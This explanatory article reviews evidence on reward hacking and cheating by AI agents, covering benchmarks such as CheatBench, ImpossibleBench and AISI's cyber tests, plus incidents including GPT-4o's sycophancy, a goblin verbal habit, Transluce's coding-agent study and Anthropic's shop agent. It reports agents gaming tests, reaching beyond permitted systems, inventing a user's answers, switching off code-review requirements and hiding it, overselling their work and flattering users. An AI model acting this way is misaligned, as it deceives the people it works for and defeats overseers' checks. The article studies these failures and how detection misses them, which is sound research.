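In October 2025, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. Any program that passes must have exploited the tests, so researchers don't need to judge what the agent was trying to do. Thaman argues that *ImpossibleBench* measures whether a model can fake a success, while his own benchmark measures whether it will do so when it doesn't need to.

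*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different concern, that counting some test repairs as cheating would exaggerate the problem. An agent that finds a contradictory test may repair it and tell the user, and many users would want that.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests it had designed to measure skill at attacking computer systems. In each task, the agent must find a hidden "flag" without leaving the permitted systems or breaking the stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt to go outside those limits as cheating, even if it fails.

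AISI ran five models 475 times each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. All five cheated, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Sampling error alone is two or three percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

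One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The agent tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was permitted, and AISI allows that some may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor way to detect cheating.

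### Planted temptations

CheatBench gives agents difficult tasks and plants a shortcut. In one task, the agent enters a competition to work out where a photo was taken, using only visual clues. The image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. CheatBench counts it as cheating if the agent tries to read that file, but not if it only notices the metadata.

Most of the instructions make clear that the agent should do its own work, but they don't list what it must not do. Phan and colleagues argue that people usually assign work this way, since an interviewer doesn't need to tell a candidate not to copy someone else's answer. An explicit prohibition could also alert the agent that it is being tested.

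In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 failed seven checks and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using this work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but it opened the file in its next command.

Average scores across ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7 among the nine agents tested. Scores also varied widely by category. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% in five categories but 62% in mathematics, while GPT-6 Sol scored 100% in creative writing and 0% in software engineering. All nine agents scored at least 52% in mathematics, where the temptation is to use an existing proof. Some may have treated reading the proof as ordinary research, even though the instructions called for independent work.

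The overall score is also not quite a share of runs, because one category measures how far an agent shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion, and another counts a task if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes a tracker that includes 25 scenarios for reward hacking. The Bulgarian news site Fakti reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One scenario in 25 would be 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scoring. Fakti doesn't explain how Gray Swan judged the runs.

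CheatBench also covers three of these models. Claude Opus 5.5 scores by far the lowest of the three on both tests, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash score above 50% on both. But Grok and Gemini rank in opposite order on the two tests, and all three models score higher on CheatBench.

| Test | What the agent faces | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark, from Thaman | Work it can do honestly, with shortcuts available | An exploit in the run's record | 0–13.9% across 13 models |
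| *ImpossibleBench* | Programming tests that contradict the task | Passing | More cheating by more capable models, except Claude |
| AISI's cyber tests | Hacking tasks with written limits | Any attempt to go outside the limits | 7.8–14.1% across five models |
| CheatBench, from Phan and colleagues | Hard work with a planted shortcut | Usually an attempt to use the shortcut | 11–78% across nine agents |
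| Gray Swan's tracker, reported by Fakti | 25 scenarios | Seeking a score instead of the task's goal | 0.8–62.8% among the models named |

### Why the rates are so far apart

The reported rate depends partly on what researchers measure. Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times. It tries to cheat in 20 runs, passes by cheating in 10 of those, and passes honestly in another 5. The rate is 20% if researchers count attempts to cheat, 10% if they count successful cheating, and 67% (10 out of 15) if they measure the share of passes that came from cheating.

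Published figures differ in this way. The US standards agency NIST counted the times that agents solved tasks in a hacking test by finding answers online. It found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it examined. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a much higher figure from Cursor, which makes programming software. Cursor used another model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful runs.

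Whether an act is cheating can also depend on the test. Looking up an existing fix usually saves everyone time when a programmer is at work, but it may be cheating in a job interview. Phan and colleagues found that cheating fell sharply when they changed the wording of a chess task. In an earlier version, agents had to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which an agent might take as permission to use chess software. Phan and colleagues instead asked the agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players.

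Agents also cheat more when a task is difficult or impossible to do honestly. Rogero reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a demanding programming benchmark. Thaman did not test that model, but the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero on his standard tasks.

The measured rate also depends on the choice of judge. Thaman's software applies fixed rules, and he checked 50 runs that it had flagged and 50 that it had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and he found no exploits in the unflagged ones. This is reassuring, but finding none in 50 is compatible with exploits in almost 6% of unflagged runs. Since most runs are unflagged, that would more than double the total number of exploits.

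AISI used a language model to review each run and treats its results as a lower bound. BaitBench's judges, by contrast, could infer reward hacking from a gap between public and hidden scores. This is one reason its 57.1% is hard to compare with these figures.

Judges also can't rely on agents to explain their exploits. In Thaman's study, the models that showed their reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, often describing them as a way to save time. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning, though some considered whether an action was cheating and took it anyway.

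All these tests could miss the clinic's agent, because it cancels appointments with an ordinary tool, opens no forbidden file and doesn't tamper with the evaluator. Thaman deliberately focuses on exploits of the measurement, not on every case in which an objective omits something people want. A low score on his benchmark would therefore be little evidence about whether an agent would cancel the appointments.

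### Training on scores that agents can exploit

Rewarding an agent for cheating during training makes it more likely to cheat. The DeepSeek comparison is consistent with this, and Rogero cites more direct evidence from the Alibaba team that trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, a programming model. The training tasks came from real software projects, so agents could look for existing solutions on the code-hosting site GitHub. When the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

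The Qwen team also compared benchmark scores during training with and without a block on reward hacking. Rogero presents the results as evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself. The comparison is useful, but a benchmark score reflects both the problems an agent has learned to solve and the answers it has learned to look up. Counting attempted workarounds at each stage of training would test Rogero's explanation more directly.

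Blocking shortcuts can also fail if one is missed, because the remaining shortcut still earns a reward and training may strengthen the habit of searching for gaps. Thaman's hardening result is encouraging for a fixed model, but it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model for months in an environment with a few weaknesses left.

### Harder tasks and clearer instructions

Thaman made harder versions of his tasks by adding data, hidden checks and tighter limits on time and memory. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23. Every model's exploit rate rose, and the average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%.

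Thaman concludes that agents cheat when honest work becomes too complex compared with the available shortcut. The consistent increase in exploits supports this, though the increases for the two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks are too small to be statistically significant. The harder versions also contained more decoys. Thaman says the available exploits stayed the same, but elsewhere he lists decoys among the material an agent might misuse, so the harder tasks may have added opportunities to cheat as well as work.

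Exploit rates also rose sharply in five-step chains. The agents could check their own work in the first four steps, but the fifth depended on data or measurements they couldn't see. An agent that doesn't know whether its honest answer will pass has more reason to look for another way to pass.

Telling agents not to cheat has mixed results. In 2025, METR tried several instructions on a task where agents reward hacked 80% of the time. According to Rogero, "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. When METR asked agents to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, the rate rose to 95%. All the rates are multiples of 5%, so they may come from only about 20 runs each, and the differences could be due to chance.

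Phan and colleagues reminded agents not to cheat, using either "Don't cheat!" or a sentence asking the agent to solve the problem itself. These reminders could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to solve the problem itself. Mantas Mazeika, who helped develop CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that clear instructions can sometimes limit cheating. He warns that imprecise ones can have unintended effects because current models follow instructions almost too readily.

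An agent might also behave better if it suspects a test, which would make low cheating rates hard to interpret. Phan and colleagues looked for this effect, but agents that wrote that someone might be testing their honesty did not cheat less often. Agents probably voice such suspicions most often when they have noticed a shortcut, though, and those agents also have the best opportunity to cheat. A fair test would vary the agents' suspicion while keeping the shortcut equally visible.

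### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero describes studies that disagree on whether more capable models reward hack more. In Cursor's study, they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same tendency, except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, a 2026 test of long programming tasks, found less reward hacking among more capable models. AISI saw no clear trend.

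Thaman's figures also show only a weak relationship between success rate and exploit rate, with a correlation of about 0.26 across his 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had the two highest success rates, at 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%.

A simple model can explain much of the disagreement. An agent takes a shortcut if honest work looks too hard, it finds a shortcut and it chooses to use it:

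P(exploit) = P(honest work looks too hard) × P(finds a shortcut) × P(uses it)

Here the second and third probabilities apply once the earlier conditions hold. Greater capability should lower the first factor and raise the second. The third depends more on training. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Looks too hard | Finds a shortcut | Uses it | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
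| Weaker agent, ordinary task | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Stronger agent, ordinary task | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Weaker agent, impossible task | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Stronger agent, impossible task | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

In the model, the stronger agent cheats slightly less when it can do the work and much more when it can't. This fits the contrast between *SpecBench* and *ImpossibleBench*, and differences in training could explain why one developer's agents depart from the trend. The model is less helpful for Cursor's study, where stronger agents tended to cheat more even though honest solutions existed. Those agents could save effort by retrieving a known solution, even when they could have written one themselves.

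Newer models may also be more willing to cheat, not just better at finding ways to do it. On matched tasks in CheatBench, earlier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less even when they found an opportunity, a difference that capability alone doesn't explain.

Even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, the harm could grow. AISI points out that more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.

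### How good is the evidence?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties that might lead people to lose control of AI systems. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the right property, covered enough of it and was likely to generalise beyond the experiment. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability that reward hacking will occur.

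The rating came from two studies. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models would cheat at chess. The reviewers agreed that this measured the right behaviour, but they had concerns about the prompts, how little the prompts varied, and how precisely the study defined the behaviour. In the later CheatBench experiment, changing one sentence of a different chess prompt greatly reduced cheating, which shows why such concerns matter.

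Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. A few of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of runs, but further training against simpler exploits did not eliminate it. The reviewers urged caution on all three questions, mainly because the sequence of training tasks was artificial and might not arise in ordinary development.

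These two studies examine different things, so their agreement is weaker support than two tests of the same behaviour. When Uuk and colleagues considered how stricter reviewers might score them, the rating for reward hacking fell to "speculative", while more generous scoring left it at "weakly plausible".

The review has its own limits. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, before any of the main tests compared here appeared. They also favoured influential studies, which are more likely to report striking results. And the reviewers saw assessments written by language models, so their scores were not entirely independent.

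The newer tests address some of the criticism. CheatBench covers many kinds of work, and AISI found cheating in tests that were not designed to provoke it. But people still chose the tasks and, in CheatBench, planted the shortcuts. An agent that cheats in 78% of tasks designed to tempt it may cheat far less often in ordinary work, where many tasks offer no obvious shortcut. And as Phan and colleagues acknowledge, a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

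## What has gone wrong in real use?

Five cases show some of what can go wrong outside deliberate tests, when nobody has planted a shortcut and the fault may lie in an objective that everyone considered reasonable. The oldest case doesn't involve an agent, and in several nobody was trying to cheat.

### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use software to decide who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used example. The health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

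Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that sicker patients tend to spend more on health care, which is why cost seems a sensible proxy for illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so the system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. If two patients have the same four chronic conditions, but one often can't afford the bus fare and sees a doctor half as often, a program that predicts costs perfectly will rank that patient lower.

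At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra care, and those from the 55th to the 96th might qualify if their doctor agreed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" from 17.7% to 46.5%. These are percentages of the patients who get help, not of all Black patients. The slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias* show that the fast-track group was 18% Black and would have been 47% Black without the bias.

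The program predicted costs accurately for both groups, as its designers intended, and didn't search for a loophole. It learned from records of past spending, which could not show that it had overlooked someone who needed care. Checking its predictions against actual costs would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with patients' health. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls this label bias, because the error is in the label, the quantity a program learns to predict.

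The manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's check extends them to more patients but not to other companies' programs. The 86% reduction is what the revised program could achieve, and it doesn't show how many health systems adopted it.

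### Ratings that favoured agreement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

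OpenAI wanted an assistant that was useful and honest. During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. They can also rate a reply long before they know whether its advice was good. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

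The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1 point and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If each of three changes shifts 15% of the total weight to user ratings, the combined scores are:

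| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 15% | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 45% | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Together, these three changes make the flattering reply score slightly higher than the honest one, so training makes flattery more likely. Any one of them alone would leave the honest reply well ahead.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal rewarded. An independent check would have needed a measure that training had not used, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

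After two days of monitoring, OpenAI found that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. It doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the new signal, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from user ratings. OpenAI also doesn't estimate how many people acted on bad advice.

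### A verbal habit that spread between models

The next OpenAI case is less serious, but the company traced its cause in more detail. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, for which OpenAI trained its models to be playful. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward for this personality also favoured metaphors about creatures. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems during training, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward was higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for those without.

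After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. This works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that personality. OpenAI then found many examples containing these words in the data it used to train GPT-5.5. Developers often train models on text that earlier models wrote, so a habit that one model learns from a reward can appear in the next model's training data as an example of good writing. This case combines two of the faults described at the start, because the reward was misspecified and the model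 carried what it learned into conversations where the reward had never applied.

Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the investigation. No failing test had revealed the habit, and the numbers didn't seem alarming until it became more obvious in GPT-5.4 a few months later. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs and find the reward responsible.

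OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention such creatures unless relevant. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reports that the public learned of the instruction from Wired before OpenAI had explained it.

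OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, which gives good evidence that the reward encouraged mentions of goblins. The evidence for how the habit spread is less direct. If it had transferred, we would expect similar growth with and without the personality, but another reward that favoured the same words could also produce that pattern. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without, would show whether the reward caused the spread.

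### What coding agents do with checks on their work

In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, measured misconduct in 8,600 sessions in which people had used coding agents for real work. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for two behaviours:

- Overselling means telling the user something that would make the work seem better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. The agent need not intend to mislead, but it must have been able to give an accurate report easily.
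- Monitor evasion means weakening or bypassing a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. It counts even if the agent admits it, or correctly believes that the check is irrelevant to the change.

In both cases, the user wants software that works and has passed the project's reviews. The proxy is whatever makes the work appear finished, such as the agent's summary or passing tests.

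Transluce called a case severe if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences. In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. Each time, the agent made up a choice and attributed it to the user. It then saved these choices in a file that other agents would treat as final. In another session, an agent found that its code needed a review before it could be merged into the main version of a project. It switched off the requirement, merged the code and switched the requirement back on, telling the user only "Merging now".

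| Sessions | Behaviour | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In its conclusion, Transluce applies the SWE-chat rates for severe cases to all 8,600 transcripts, but each rate is about 1.1% if we combine the two sets. The rates may differ so much between the sets because of the users, their projects or how they instructed the agents, and the study can't separate these explanations.

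One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion. That user's projects had detailed rules about code review, so the agents had more rules to break. The 1.9% rate is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on this user's sessions. It also includes many sessions that had no check to evade, so the rate in sessions with checks must be higher.

The results also mostly describe one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce assessed for overselling. Other models had much higher or lower rates, but some had fewer than 50 sessions, and people used them for different tasks.

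Claude Opus 5 judged every session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then gave the strongest argument against each severe verdict. Transluce's staff reviewed the disagreements while refining the instructions. This procedure should remove many false alarms, but it can't recover cases that the first judge missed. Transluce found that omissions, such as an agent calling its work ready without running the required reviews, were particularly hard to catch.

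The totals mix different kinds of fault. In one of the milder cases, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working", although it couldn't log in to see the page. It had written the link and the release had succeeded, so this was more an overconfident inference than an invention. Severe monitor evasion more often looks like a fault in the objective. In one session, the agent noted that the user had explicitly asked for a certain process, but skipped it because it decided the fix was too small to need it. More information would not have helped, because the agent already knew what the user wanted.

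Written rules did not reliably prevent this behaviour. One project used an automatic block to stop a coordinating agent from editing code, but the agent deleted the block's trigger. Transluce attributes many of these cases to overeagerness. Because it studied finished sessions, it could not intervene, and it couldn't always tell whether users minded. For example, after one agent repeatedly overrode the protection on a project's main version, the user asked for more changes and may have either approved of the overrides or not noticed them.

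### A shop with an agent in charge

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius searched the web for products, set prices, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack, while people stocked the shelves. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which began by making it the owner and telling it "to generate profits".

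The shop lost money. Its biggest loss came from metal cubes that Claudius sold for less than it had paid. Claudius also ignored a $100 offer for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Most of these failures did not come from a misspecified instruction, since the instruction was close to what Anthropic wanted. The discounts are harder to explain. Customers talked Claudius into giving them numerous discount codes and some free items. When an employee questioned its 25% staff discount, pointing out that 99% of customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed. After further discussion, it announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

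Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, an objective from training was competing with the shop's instruction. But Anthropic also reports that Claudius had trouble with memory, so it may have lost track of its decision to stop giving discounts. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic could put the decision at the top of every prompt. If Claudius still gave discounts, better memory would not fix the problem.

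| What happened | Most likely fault |
|---|---|
| Claudius invented a payment account | False belief |
| It sold metal cubes below cost without checking prices | Lack of research |
| It claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer | Loss of coherence over a long run |
| It brought back discounts after agreeing to end them | Learned wish to please, or poor memory |
| It accepted an unsupported claim about how staff had voted | Poor judgement of evidence |

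Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) update describes the last example, from the project's second phase. Staff were choosing a name for a new agent that would manage Claudius. One employee claimed, without giving evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain option, and Claudius ended up announcing that a human colleague had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to overrule it.

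The new agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets such as 100 items in a week. Such a target is another proxy, since a shop can sell more items by pricing them below cost. The agent also set minimum profit margins, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

This change could cost more than it saves. For example, a 25% discount on a $20 item costs the shop $5, while a full refund costs it $20. If 100 such discounts fell to 20, the shop would save $400, and a report that counted only discounts would show a large improvement. But if refunds also rose from 20 to 60, the shop would spend $800 more on them.

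Cash had the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents also welcomed a proposed contract to fix the price of onions for January, not knowing that an unusual US law bans such contracts. They cancelled the plan as soon as an employee told them about the law.

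The shop did better in the second phase, and weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared. By July 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described it as profitable. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. But newer models arrived along with these changes, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals, so it's unclear how much each change helped.

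The shop is also an unusual case of real use. Its money and products were real, but many of its customers worked for the company that made the model and enjoyed trying to trick it. Its failures show what a persistent customer can achieve, but an ordinary shop would probably face such behaviour less often.

### How serious were the failures, and who noticed?

How deliberate an agent's behaviour looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The cost program had no plan and took no action of its own, but its output helped determine who received medical care, while the agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to deceive a scorer. The size of the mistake in the objective is also a poor guide. OpenAI's two cases both began with a reward that slightly favoured the wrong feature of a reply. Rewarding mentions of goblins annoyed or amused users, but rewarding agreement produced a model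 that could encourage someone to act on a bad impulse.

The measures people already used often failed to reveal the fault. The cost program predicted costs well, users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model, and coding agents reported their work was done. The shop was easier to assess because its objective was profit and it was plainly losing money.

Reading a random sample of sessions can help when the usual measure looks good. If 1.9% of sessions contain severe monitor evasion, the chance of finding at least one case in a sample of 50 is

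1 − 0.981⁵⁰ ≈ 0.62

A company would need to read about 156 sessions to raise this chance to 95%, or nearly 3,000 if the rate were 0.1%. These figures assume that the reader recognises every case, which is optimistic because Transluce found omissions hard to spot.

A post on the online forum LessWrong describes a collection of more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking that people chose to report from real use, ranging from minor inconveniences to losses of thousands of dollars. Such reports can show that a kind of failure happens outside laboratories and suggest what to test for, but they can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from.

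People are also more likely to report failures that are obvious, damaging or funny. A report may not include enough detail to tell whether the agent pursued the wrong objective or made an ordinary mistake. An agent that deleted someone's files, for example, may have ignored a restriction in order to finish the task, or misread the name of a folder. The forum post suggests that losses have been small because people still give agents small jobs, and that losses will grow as the jobs get bigger. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with this collection.

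The five cases are not a random sample either. Companies chose to publish three of them, and researchers could study the others because they had access to medical records or transcripts. Collections of complaints are especially likely to miss failures like the cost program's, because a patient who never received extra care would have had little reason to suspect a prediction about spending.

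## Can an agent investigate what people want?

The clinic's agent has no reason to ask whether the clinic minds the cancellations, because it treats its instruction as final. One proposal is to have the agent serve the clinic's goal while uncertain what that goal is. The agent would then treat the instruction as evidence about the goal, as a new receptionist does. If she were told to reduce missed appointments, she would guess that the clinic wants patients to be seen, and she would ask before cancelling anything.

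### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, s, such as the clinic's bookings
- actions for the person, aᴴ, and for the robot, aᴿ
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state
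- a set of possible goals, of which the person knows the true one, θ, and the robot does not
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the goal
- starting probabilities for the state and the goal, which both players know
- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which can give later rewards less weight.

Both players try to maximise the same total:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)]

The robot therefore has a reason to learn the goal, and the person has a reason to teach it, even without a separate reward for learning or teaching. The robot also doesn't copy the person's desires. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

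To teach a robot what she wants, a person may have to act differently than she would alone. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. Alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But if the robot started with every θ equally likely and assumed she was acting alone, it would see the two paperclips, estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

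Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about the goal to act optimally. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games in which players have private information, though it is still hard.

### When is it worth asking?

Suppose the clinic's agent assigns probability p to the clinic wanting only fewer recorded missed appointments. If so, cancelling the 30 risky bookings is worth 12. Otherwise the clinic wants patients to be seen, and cancelling is worth −18. Reminders are worth 5 either way, because the agent doesn't yet know whether patients forget. Asking the manager subtracts 1 from the total, and she answers truthfully.

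If the agent cancels without asking, it expects

12p − 18(1 − p) = 30p − 18

If it asks, it will cancel after one answer and send reminders after the other, so it expects

12p + 5(1 − p) − 1 = 7p + 4

| p | Cancel without asking | Ask first | Send reminders without asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −15.0 | 4.7 | 5 | Reminders |
| 0.50 | −3.0 | 7.5 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 5 | Ask |
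| 0.98 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 5 | Cancel |

The agent stops asking when 30p − 18 exceeds 7p + 4, which happens when p exceeds 22/23, or about 0.957. Put another way, an unasked cancellation saves the cost of a question, which is 1, but if the agent is wrong it loses 23, the difference between 5 and −18. It should ask whenever

(1 − p) × 23 > 1

This is the value of information again, applied to a question about the goal. If the penalty for each question were only 0.1, the agent would keep asking until it was 99.6% sure.

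A confident agent therefore stops asking, which is sensible only if its confidence is justified. Suppose agents at 100 clinics are each 98% sure. If 98 are right, the other two lose a total of 46 points by not asking, while asking at every clinic would have lost 100. If only 80 are right, the agents that are wrong lose 460 points. The agents behave the same way in both cases, so nobody gets a question that might have revealed the problem.

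### How much does an instruction reveal?

The agent needs some way to arrive at p. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the assumption that designers tend to choose an objective that works well in the situations they have in mind. They write this as

P(stated objective | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

V measures how well the resulting behaviour would serve the true goal in those situations, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing objectives. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to form a belief about the goal.

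In a simplified clinic, the manager can write either "reduce recorded misses" or "see more patients", and the agent begins with p = 0.5. Suppose she chose the first wording without realising that the agent could cancel bookings. In the situation she imagined, both wordings lead to reminders, so her choice reveals nothing and p stays at 0.5. If she did know, her choice is evidence that she accepts cancellations, and how strong it is depends on β:

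| What the agent assumes | p | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The manager never considered cancellations | 0.50 | Asks |
| She considered them, β = 0.1 | 0.88 | Asks |
| She considered them, β = 0.2 | 0.99 | Cancels |

The agent in the last row has merely assumed that the manager chooses her words more carefully.

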